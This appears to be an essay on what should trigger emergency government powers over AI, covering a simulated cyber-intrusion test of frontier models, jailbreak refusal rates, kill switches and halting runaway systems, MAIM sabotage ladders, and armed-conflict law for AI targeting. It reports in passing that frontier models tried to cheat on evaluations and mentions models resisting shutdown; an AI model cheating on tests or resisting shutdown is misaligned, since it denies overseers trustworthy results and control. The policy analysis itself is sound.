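# What should trigger emergency governance of AI: perceived threat or participation in conflict

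## What an emergency trigger is and how it can go wrong

Emergency governance of AI means temporary powers over AI that go beyond ordinary regulation and should end when the emergency does. These powers let a government restrict, halt or take over an AI capability. Each power needs a trigger, the condition that must hold before anyone may use it. The three main candidates are that a government perceives a threat, that a state or an AI system takes part in armed conflict, and that a measured capability or an incident crosses a fixed threshold. The choice of trigger affects how early a government can act and how often it will act unnecessarily.

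A test from late 2026 illustrates the problem. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes how OpenAI models performed against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had hardened the network, and nobody had planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

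Suppose a minister reads this on the day it appears, and nobody has yet used these two models to attack a real network. (Attacks with some help from AI already happen. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled".) The minister has a worrying test result but no victim. Should the government step in?

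### What the test measured

GPT-6.2 Astra is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. AISI's exercise was a capability evaluation, in which testers give a model a task and record whether it succeeds. This shows them what the model can do under test conditions, but not whether anyone will use it that way.

The test conditions made the models' task easier. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a router error let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI intended. But AISI thinks better tooling, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the results, Help Net Security reports. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated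 network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

Developers use safeguards to limit users' access to a model's abilities. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add filters. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, as The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* explains. People "jailbreak" a model by finding requests that get past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, though about one request in twelve still got through.

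These barriers depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and a government cannot count on recalling every copy afterwards. Ding and Anderson point out in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like such models because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open models trail the frontier by four to six months, and expects abilities like Astra's to appear in open models during 2027. So the minister probably has months to decide before losing some of the options.

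### The five parts of an emergency power

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that the common picture of the power to stop an AI system as a switch hides the legal work involved. It asks what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. An emergency power needs to be divided slightly differently because it covers more than stopping and has to end. Its five parts are the trigger, the evidence required, the person or body that decides, the measures allowed, and how the power ends.

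An emergency trigger is a condition that activates a government's emergency plans or powers. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggested in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US government decide in advance which "red-lines" or "triggers" activate its response plans. Chatham House, the British policy institute, goes further and wants contingency powers to start automatically under conditions governments define beforehand.

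Even a precise trigger, such as "the model can break into hardened networks", leaves open what counts as proof, including whether one test or the developer's word is enough. Under the proposal in the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, public anxiety or a laboratory's unexamined warning would not be enough, and a technical body independent of the company could make the finding. That would be difficult because, as Perez observes, much of the evidence about AI agents comes from the regulated firm, and the AI system can corrupt it. He cites a July 2026 AISI report in which every frontier model tested tried to cheat on evaluations.

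Older technologies differ widely in who can trigger an emergency stop. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, while railway passengers can raise an alarm that drivers and controllers then check. With AI agents, the developer, the customer running the system and the owner of the computers can each halt part of it, but Perez finds no single actor with authority over the whole. A government could take that authority for itself, but the trigger would be self-judging if the body using the power also decided whether the condition for using it was met, with little or no outside review. The Cato Institute proposal would let a US state governor act at once, but the declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.

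The measures range from mild to drastic. Chatham House lists rapid requests for data and temporary limits on operations. It also distinguishes circuit breakers, which trip when a model produces a particular kind of dangerous output, from kill switches, which pause or shut down the system. More drastic measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) include tracking a runaway system by its internet address and shutting down the data centres that contain it.

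Aviation has a good model for ending an emergency power. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return. Flights could resume when each aircraft had received specified corrections, so ending the order depended on proof that the risk had been removed, as Perez recounts. By contrast, the US order of June 2026 restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models gave no reasons and ran "until further notice", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

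### Three families of trigger

A perceived-threat trigger allows a government to act once it judges that a capability could seriously harm it, whether or not the judgment is correct. A participation trigger allows it to act once a state, an AI system or the system's supplier takes part in armed conflict. A measured trigger allows it to act once a test result reaches a set level (a capability threshold) or a specified event occurs (an incident trigger), such as a certain number of deaths or a model resisting shutdown.

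"Participation in conflict" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A state participates when it fights. An AI system participates when it performs a task in the fighting, such as helping to choose targets, and its supplier participates by providing it for that purpose. A state can fight a war without using AI, and a company in a neutral country can supply a model to one of the armies. A law that refers only to "participation" could therefore be read as restricting either every AI developer in a country at war or only the firms whose models are used in the fighting.

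Whether the minister can act depends heavily on which trigger the law contains. If perceived threat is enough, the minister can act today. If the law requires participation in conflict or an incident, the Zero Energy result does not allow the minister to act. A capability threshold might, depending on its wording. OpenAI's top level for cyber risk, "Critical", includes a model that can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI observed something close to this, though in a simulation. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out that level.

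### False alarms and misses

A miss is the failure to use emergency powers when there is real danger, and a false alarm is their use when there is none. Perez illustrates both with simple machines. The example of a miss is from February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The example of false alarms is from an English train operator, which counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018. These caused over 4,100 minutes of delay.

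The escalator case also shows that people can fail to respond to an emergency even when the trigger is good, since the hazard was visible and the button worked. Pilots have a stricter rule that requires them to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such cases. An AI emergency law with an excellent threshold could fail the same way if officials hesitate.

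Perez had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained were misses, in which nobody stopped the system. But a database of harms leaves out most of the occasions when somebody stopped a harmless system, so a government cannot use this figure to judge whether it intervenes too little overall.

### When a warning justifies action

Reducing misses usually means accepting more false alarms. Standard decision theory gives a way to weigh one against the other. Let C be the loss from acting without need, L the loss from failing to act when action was needed, and p the probability that the danger is real. Assume for now that acting in time prevents all of L.

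If the government acts, it goes wrong only when there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it waits, it goes wrong only when the danger is real, at an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

If C = 1 and L = 99, for example, the threshold is 1/100. The government should then act on any probability of danger above 1%, even if nobody believes the danger is likely.

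The next problem is what a warning does to p. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that danger is present in 1 case in 1,000. A warning sign catches 90% of the real dangers and fires falsely in 5% of the harmless cases. Over 100,000 cases the results look like this:

| | Danger real | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No warning | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

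Of the 5,085 warnings, 90 (about 1.8%) are right, because harmless cases so outnumber dangerous ones that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Yet 1.8% is above the 1% threshold, so the government should act on every warning, even though about 98% of those interventions will be unnecessary. Acting on warnings gives a total loss of 5,985 units, compared with 9,900 for never acting and 99,900 for always acting.

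A long run of false alarms is thus poor evidence that a trigger is set too low. But a badly designed trigger would also produce one, so a government that claims to be following the rule should publish its estimates of p, C and L. People will disagree about these estimates. If danger is present in 1 case in 100, the same warning implies a 15% chance of danger. If it is present in 1 in 10,000, the chance is under 0.2%, and the government should do nothing. New AI capabilities have hardly any track record to help choose between these figures. And if L stands for human extinction, the threshold falls so close to zero that almost any suspicion would exceed it, which is a good reason not to attach sweeping powers to this formula alone.

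### Why the first measure matters

The result in this example depends on what the government does when it receives a warning. If the harm from a false alarm doubles from 1 to 2, the probability of danger needed to justify action rises to just under 2%. A warning supports a probability of only 1.8%, so it no longer justifies action. The total harm from false alarms is their number multiplied by the harm each one does, so making the first measure one-fifth as harmful reduces the total as much as making the warning sign give false alarms one-fifth as often. Officials may find it easier to make the measure less harmful than to make the warning sign more accurate.

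Mild measures usually prevent less harm. If a temporary restriction has a tenth of the full measure's false-alarm cost and averts only half the loss, using it on every warning brings the total to about 5,945, close to the full measure's 5,985. The restriction has a further advantage if it allows time for a second test. A second warning of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, raises the probability of danger from 1.8% to about 24%. That would justify a measure with a false-alarm cost of 20, for which the threshold is about 17%. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because two tests of one model may miss the same dangers, particularly if the model cheats on both.

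Temporary measures can also do lasting harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company that loses its customers during a suspension may not get them back afterward.

The minister's less drastic options include requesting OpenAI's test data, commissioning a second evaluation and asking developers of comparable models to delay any open release for a few weeks. A delay is easy to lift, unlike publication of the weights, which is close to permanent. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies similar reasoning on a larger scale. It recommends that governments preserve their capacity to restrain AI in case they later decide the risks are unacceptable, and its plan includes tracking AI chips so that new ones go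 only to monitored data centres. It warns that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, even small clusters of chips able to run them would need monitoring, and containment might become prohibitively difficult.

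## The case for acting on perceived threat

A perceived-threat trigger would let the minister act on the Zero Energy result at once. One argument for it is that some harms are permanent, so a government that waits for proof may act too late, and war comes even later than proof. Another is that governments act on their fears with or without a rule, so they should have a lawful, limited first step ready before they start acting alone. Most people who make these arguments are writing about rivalry between the US and China, so applying them to a domestic emergency law requires further argument.

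The most extreme permanent harm could come from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of it might undermine nuclear deterrence and dominate every rival. If that state lost control of it, even its allies would be in danger. An emergency law passed afterward could not reverse either outcome.

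War is a poor trigger for emergency governance. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that an attack meant to stop a rival from building AI that gives a decisive advantage has to come before the system is finished. If rivals could still deter the owner of the finished system, it would not give a decisive advantage. So a trigger that waits for the owner to start fighting comes in time only for the less dangerous systems.

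The point about war also applies to peacetime dangers. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), recounts how the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Officials later attributed it to a group with links to North Korea. Nobody was at war over the attack, so an emergency power that required armed conflict could not have been used.

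Some people who think the fear of AI is exaggerated still believe governments might act on it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, will not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. The attacker could never fully test the plan, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its behaviour and keep key systems offline. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, accepts that such a strike may be a fantasy but thinks leaders might still attack to prevent one if they believed a rival was close to being able to launch it. If Mueller is right, a technically correct reassurance does not remove the danger, and governance that starts only when the threat is real starts too late. This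 is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that every fear justifies coercion.

### How something becomes a threat

Securitization theory describes how leaders turn an issue into an emergency. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, three scholars of international relations, set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It has three steps:

1. Someone with standing, usually a political leader, declares that something people value faces a threat to its existence. It might be the state, the economy or a way of life.
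2. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. Without acceptance there has been only an attempt.
3. If the audience accepts, the leader can take measures that it would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy, seizures or a ban on trade.

The declaration is what philosophers call a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. Under the theory, an imaginary danger can become a security issue, and a real one may not if nobody persuasive takes it up. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and bargain.

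*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the theory to AI, with examples including the US effort to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. American officials can declare the threat, but European companies, politicians and voters decide whether to believe them, and those with good everyday experience of the equipment are harder to convince. In Britain, the audience did accept ministers' framing of COVID-19 as a security threat, which let ministers use resources they could not otherwise have reached, according to Wilkinson and colleagues.

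Invoking a threat trigger in an emergency law is partly a political act. AISI can report that a model broke into a network on every run, but a minister who calls that result a threat to the nation is also asking other people to grant unusual powers. The same result could therefore start an emergency in one country and pass without comment in another, depending on who makes the claim and who hears it.

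The theory is vague about who counts as the audience, but a statute can specify it. If the minister's declaration is enough to trigger emergency powers, the trigger is self-judging and there is effectively no audience. Requiring the legislature to ratify the declaration, as the Cato Institute proposes, makes the legislature the audience. It also forces the minister to state a claim that others can examine, whereas the US government gave no reasons when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

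### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known account of how states would act on a perceived AI threat is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the US research organisation Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). MAIM is partly a prediction that states will sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, and partly a proposal for making that situation more stable.

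The case for acting on perceived threat starts with how visible frontier AI development is. It needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres that give off a great deal of heat and are hard to bury. Spies can track chip purchases, construction and what a company's scientists are working on. Security at most AI laboratories was also remarkably lax when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, so a well-resourced government could probably learn about the work inside them too.

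A state tries to infer from these observations whether a rival has begun an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and design their own successors. A rival that keeps control of this process may pull so far ahead that nobody can resist it, and one that loses control endangers everyone. The observing state concludes that its survival is at stake in both cases, even if it doesn't know the rival's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

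The state then threatens sabotage. The measures form an escalation ladder, from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, an essay the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as its author's own view, argues that a ladder helps because it gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough.

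Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation. Each side can destroy the other after being attacked, so neither attacks. MAIM works mainly through denial. If a government thinks others will wreck its project before it is finished, it expects to pay for the project and get nothing. The advantage is that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

A simple calculation shows what deterrence by denial requires. Suppose a project costs K, is worth V to its government if it succeeds, and has probability q of being stopped by rivals. The government gains from starting it only if:

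(1 − q) × V > K

If V = 100 and K = 10, rivals must be able to stop the project more than 90% of the time. If V = 1,000 and K is still 10, they must be able to stop it more than 99% of the time. The more valuable superintelligence looks, the more reliable sabotage must be. This is awkward for a theory that assumes superintelligence would be worth almost everything.

Sabotage may be far less reliable than that. According to the MIRI essay, developers who discover interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that the essay's author had seen, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. In *Seeking stability in the competition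 for AI advantage*, written for the US research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that a government that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead with it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. Threats make a rival spend money on protection instead of research, and they can steer it away from the riskiest methods. A rival that ignores every warning and fortifies its data centres also reveals something about its intentions. This is a fair defence of a weaker claim. A policy that slows rivals and reveals something about their intentions is worth having, but it does not give the assurance that the analogy with nuclear deterrence suggests.

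### Which observation crosses the line?

The main objection to MAIM is that nobody knows what a state would have to observe before it attacked. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates RAND's argument that there is no obvious threshold, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

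The MIRI essay sets three conditions for a usable red line. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing it, and outsiders must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Intelligence recursion does badly on the first two. Companies already let AI write software, and it is a short step from there to AI running its own research. AI's share of the work also rises gradually, so a rival can advance in small increments, none of which seems worth a war. By the time it is clear that the rival has crossed the line, there may be little time left to respond.

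Drawing the line earlier, at some level of ability, creates other problems. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, so it is hard to limit one without limiting the other. Developers have trouble predicting how capable their next model will be, and users can make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. The essay argues that this is circular, because the threat is credible only if states can already tell when someone has crossed the line.

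Governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Senior US officials said they had not expected it. Analysts who count chips and data centres will tend to miss progress that comes from better algorithms. Fear can also escalate, because a state that expects an attack has a reason to attack first.

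The decision rule p > C / (C + L) shows why this objection matters more for sabotage than for milder measures. If a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers, both C and L are enormous. When they are equal, a state needs to be more than 50% sure of the danger before it acts, and the kind of evidence these critics describe will seldom support that much confidence. The objection is therefore strong against missile strikes but much weaker against the minister's first steps, such as requesting test data.

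Hendrycks and Khoja defend red lines for AI in two ways. They argue that recursion is a usable one, because a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation would be recognisable and most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has seemed eager to test the threshold. Laws use words like "reasonable" and still constrain people. States could begin with deliberately vague lines and clarify them in talks, using minor sabotage as a warning if the talks failed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" alone would mean too little to serve as a threshold.

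I find neither comparison fully convincing.

Everyone can see a power grid collapse, but a training run is hidden inside a building. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court eventually decides what it meant, and no court has authority over both the US and China. A somewhat vague threat trigger is less dangerous in a domestic statute than between nuclear powers, because domestic courts can interpret it. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence. Abandoning MAIM would not make rivals less afraid or better informed.

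Later proposals try to reduce either the guesswork or the fear. The MIRI essay proposes moving the line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Mazarr proposes that the US and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each stay close to the frontier and make its society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, in this case of the AI industry and the systems around it.

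Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment looks like the last chance to stop it. He says most reports on official Chinese perceptions describe experts who see no such moment approaching and who care as much about applying AI widely as about having the best model. He concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change their minds.

These plans conflict with MAIM over what it means to protect a data centre. Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and harden AI facilities so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening as evidence of a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds another risk: if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. A government that writes "preparation for an AI breakout" into its threat trigger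 would have to decide whether hardening counts, and a rival's purely defensive measures could set off the trigger.

### When racing creates the threat

A government may respond to a perceived threat by trying to build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman argue that this defeats its own purpose. They accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and want to survive. If so, a rival will see the project as a threat to its own existence, and may spy on it, sabotage it or attack. The racing state escapes this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, which contradicts the assumptions; if it can hide the project, which is unlikely at the necessary scale; or if its rivals think they can win, which means the race is close enough to lose.

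Winning brings its own risks. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Even under control, it would give a few people at home extraordinary power. For these reasons Katzke and Futerman think each side would rather that both held back than that it raced alone. They call this a trust dilemma. The numbers below are only an illustration of what one state gains in each case:

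| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

Let r be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4r on average, and racing is worth 3r + (1 − r), or 2r + 1, so holding back is better when r is above one half. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the state would do better by racing whatever the rival did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over whether the value of racing alone is nearer 3 or 5, which nobody has measured.

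In a trust dilemma, the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other, so the measures that a threat trigger allows can reduce or increase the threat. If a government uses emergency powers to pause a training run and lets outsiders verify the pause, its rival has reason to trust it more. If it uses them to take over an AI company and move the work into a secret military programme, the rival will probably trust it less and start racing. A law that simply says the government may "take control" would allow both as emergency governance.

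The argument therefore depends on verification, and experts disagree about whether verification is possible. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so checking one would expose the secrets of the other. They propose that leading states and companies make military systems recognisable by adopting standards such as watermarks or distinct hardware.

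### Acceptance, agreement and coercion

Suppose a state becomes convinced that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state can accept this, negotiate an agreement beforehand, or threaten to obstruct the deployment.

States accept a loss of power more often than the argument from fear implies. In the 1940s, when only the US had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, which was working to get them. Britain gave way to the US as the leading power without fighting it, and Soviet leaders accepted the end of their own state in 1991 without a major war. These cases don't show that a great power facing superintelligence would be likely to do the same, but they count against the idea that a frightened state is bound to attack.

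An agreement would need to cover how safe the system must be before anyone uses it and what its owner may use it for. States might easily agree on using it to cure cancer but find it much harder to agree on fundamental physics research, which could lead to new weapons. The owner would also have to prove that it was complying. Possible methods include inspecting training data, giving notice of large training runs and installing hardware that runs certain tasks only with both states' permission. It is unclear whether these would provide enough assurance.

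Coercion is attractive because it needs no one's consent, but Iran's nuclear programme shows how it can escalate. The US and its allies imposed sanctions, Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, and Israel threatened to bomb the sites. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were citing continuing American preemption against the programme as a model for MAIM. Each step may have delayed the programme, but when the delay was too short, the obvious next move was a more forceful one. A threat-based law could slow this escalation by requiring a government to try inspection or negotiation first and to get fresh approval for each further step.

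### What crises have produced

Past crises offer some evidence about whether governments would use a power to act early. Wilkinson and colleagues examine three and argue that governments rarely build lasting international rules from foresight alone. In their account, a crisis makes it harder for governments to do nothing and weakens the people who normally block change, but only for a while.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value worldwide and hurt all the major economies at once. Experts understood fairly well how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to respond. Afterward, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed the Basel III rules on bank capital. Regulators now score the world's largest banks, and those that score above a set level automatically face closer supervision and extra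 capital requirements. Poorer countries had little say in the response or the reforms.

After the WannaCry ransomware attack, Britain centralised its response to cyber crises, but little international governance followed. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. The ransomware locked files at over a third of England's National Health Service trusts and cost the service £92 million. Some trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by registering a web address.

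COVID-19 was a large enough threat to produce far more cooperation than it did. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce its advice, and governments chose their own responses, from voluntary measures in Sweden to strict confinement in China. Arguments about where the virus came from and whom to blame made cooperation harder. Nearly every government perceived a threat, but they also needed to agree on what the threat was and to have an institution able to act on it.

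This evidence is awkward for supporters of a threat trigger. In all three cases the main reforms followed the harm, and the unused fix for WannaCry suggests that even a good warning and an easy fix may not lead to action. This could mean that governments need a power that makes early action easier, or that officials would not use such a power. Three crises can't settle this, especially since a study of crises leaves out the warnings that governments heeded in time. The Chatham House paper does mention one agreement that did not follow a sudden disaster, the 2016 Kigali Amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. US-led negotiators had drafted the plan years before countries adopted it.

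The paper recommends similar preparation for AI, including the automatic contingency powers that Chatham House wants governments to define beforehand. Governments could take the conditions for triggering them from their national risk registers, which list the emergencies they plan for. Breaching an agreed red line, such as the use of AI to design a biological weapon, could set off threat reporting between states. Courts would limit the powers, and governments would have to be open about using them.

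Parliament can debate and list in advance the conditions that would count as a threat. In the terms of securitization theory, this moves the audience's decision to a calmer time. A minister who later invokes emergency powers has to show that a listed condition holds, which is easier to check than a claim that the nation is in danger. The list will omit dangers nobody foresaw. Parliament could cover those with a separate discretionary power that allows only data requests and short delays until it votes for anything stronger.

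## The case for acting on participation in conflict

If Parliament lists in advance the conditions for using emergency powers, war is one of the easiest to check. Outsiders can usually tell when two countries are fighting by comparing satellite images and counting the dead, without access to an AI laboratory or knowledge of a rival's plans. It is also much harder for a minister to invent a missile strike than to exaggerate what a model might do next year. The law already changes during armed conflict, when soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, prisoners are protected and commanders have duties towards civilians. An AI trigger based on armed conflict would therefore use a test that courts and armies have applied for decades.

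A trigger based on participation can also be narrow. If it covers only AI systems that take part in the fighting, a government at war gains no new power over the many models that do other work. That should appeal to anyone who worries that a government will use a vague threat to take control of a whole industry.

### When a state is at war

Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the law of armed conflict applies to any armed conflict between states, even if they have not declared war or one of them denies being at war. The standard definition of armed conflict comes from the 1995 *Tadić* decision of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Under that definition, an armed conflict exists between states whenever they resort to armed force. Fighting between a government and an armed group, or between two such groups, counts only if the violence is protracted and the groups are organised.

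The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, considers even a brief clash between states an armed conflict. The US operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 would probably qualify, whatever the US government called it. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) mentions reports that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude in that operation. A criminal gang that locks hospital computers for ransom would hardly ever qualify as a party to an armed conflict, because it lacks a military command structure and doesn't fight anyone.

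A conflict trigger leaves much less to the government's own judgment than a threat trigger does, because the government has to point to hostilities and a court can check whether they exist. Lawyers still disagree about whether a minor border incident counts, and the end of a conflict is harder to date than its start because ceasefires break down. A government could also meet the condition by starting a war, though it is unlikely to do so just to gain powers over software companies.

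It is harder to say when a state that helps one side becomes a party itself. On most accounts, sending money or weapons is not enough. Alexander Wentker's *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law* (2024) looks at how directly the state's contribution is connected to the fighting and how closely it coordinates with its partner. Suppose analysts in country A run an AI model on their own servers and send the coordinates of enemy vehicles to country B, which fires at them minutes later. A has probably become a party. If A only licenses the model to B, and B's officers run it, A has probably not become one, even though the same model picks out the same vehicles.

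A company can supply one side in a war while its own government stays neutral. Under a 1907 Hague Convention, a neutral state does not have to stop private firms from selling arms to either side, so a trigger that covered only states would miss such a supplier.

### When a civilian takes part

The law has no test for when an AI company joins a war, but it has one for people. Armies may not attack civilians. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts. In 2009 the ICRC published its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which does not bind states but is the usual starting point. An act has to meet three conditions:

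- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- Direct causation: the act is likely to cause that harm in a single causal step, or it is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and at the expense of another.

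Most cases depend on direct causation. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position takes part directly in hostilities, while one who drives it from a factory to a port does not. People who design or manufacture weapons usually do not take part directly either, but those who identify targets for an attack or pass tactical intelligence to the attackers do, because their work is part of a specific operation. Belligerent nexus depends on the purpose of the act, not the person's feelings about the war, but it excludes people who do not know the role they are playing, such as a driver unaware of a bomb hidden in the truck.

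Some military lawyers think the one-step rule protects too many people. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, objected that it would protect a civilian who assembles roadside bombs in a workshop, because somebody else plants them. The same disagreement would arise over a company that tunes a model for one army's targeting and then hands it over.

### A model that ranks targets

Imagine a company that licenses a language model to an army. The army puts it inside a targeting system, where it ranks possible targets before officers choose which to attack. Applying the ICRC's conditions here is only an analogy. They determine when an enemy may attack a person, and a model is not a person. Nor is a company, so a lawyer would have to judge the acts of its staff one at a time. With that warning, the results might look like this:

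| | The model ranks targets for tonight's raid | Engineers train and license a general model | An engineer adjusts the ranking for tonight's raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Yes | Possibly, much later | Yes |
| Direct causation | Yes, as part of the attack | No | Probably |
| Belligerent nexus | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

The model's ranking is close to the work of a human intelligence officer, whom the guidance would count as a participant. Training the model is closer to designing a weapon, which the guidance would not count. An engineer who fixes the ranking for a particular raid has moved from the second kind of work to the first, perhaps without noticing. An emergency law built on this analogy would place duties on whoever runs the model in the operation, and on the developer only when its staff joined in.

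That division is sensible in some ways, but it leaves out the people who decide what the model will refuse to do. They work long before any attack and several causal steps away from it, but they may have more influence over how the model behaves in war than the engineer on the night shift.

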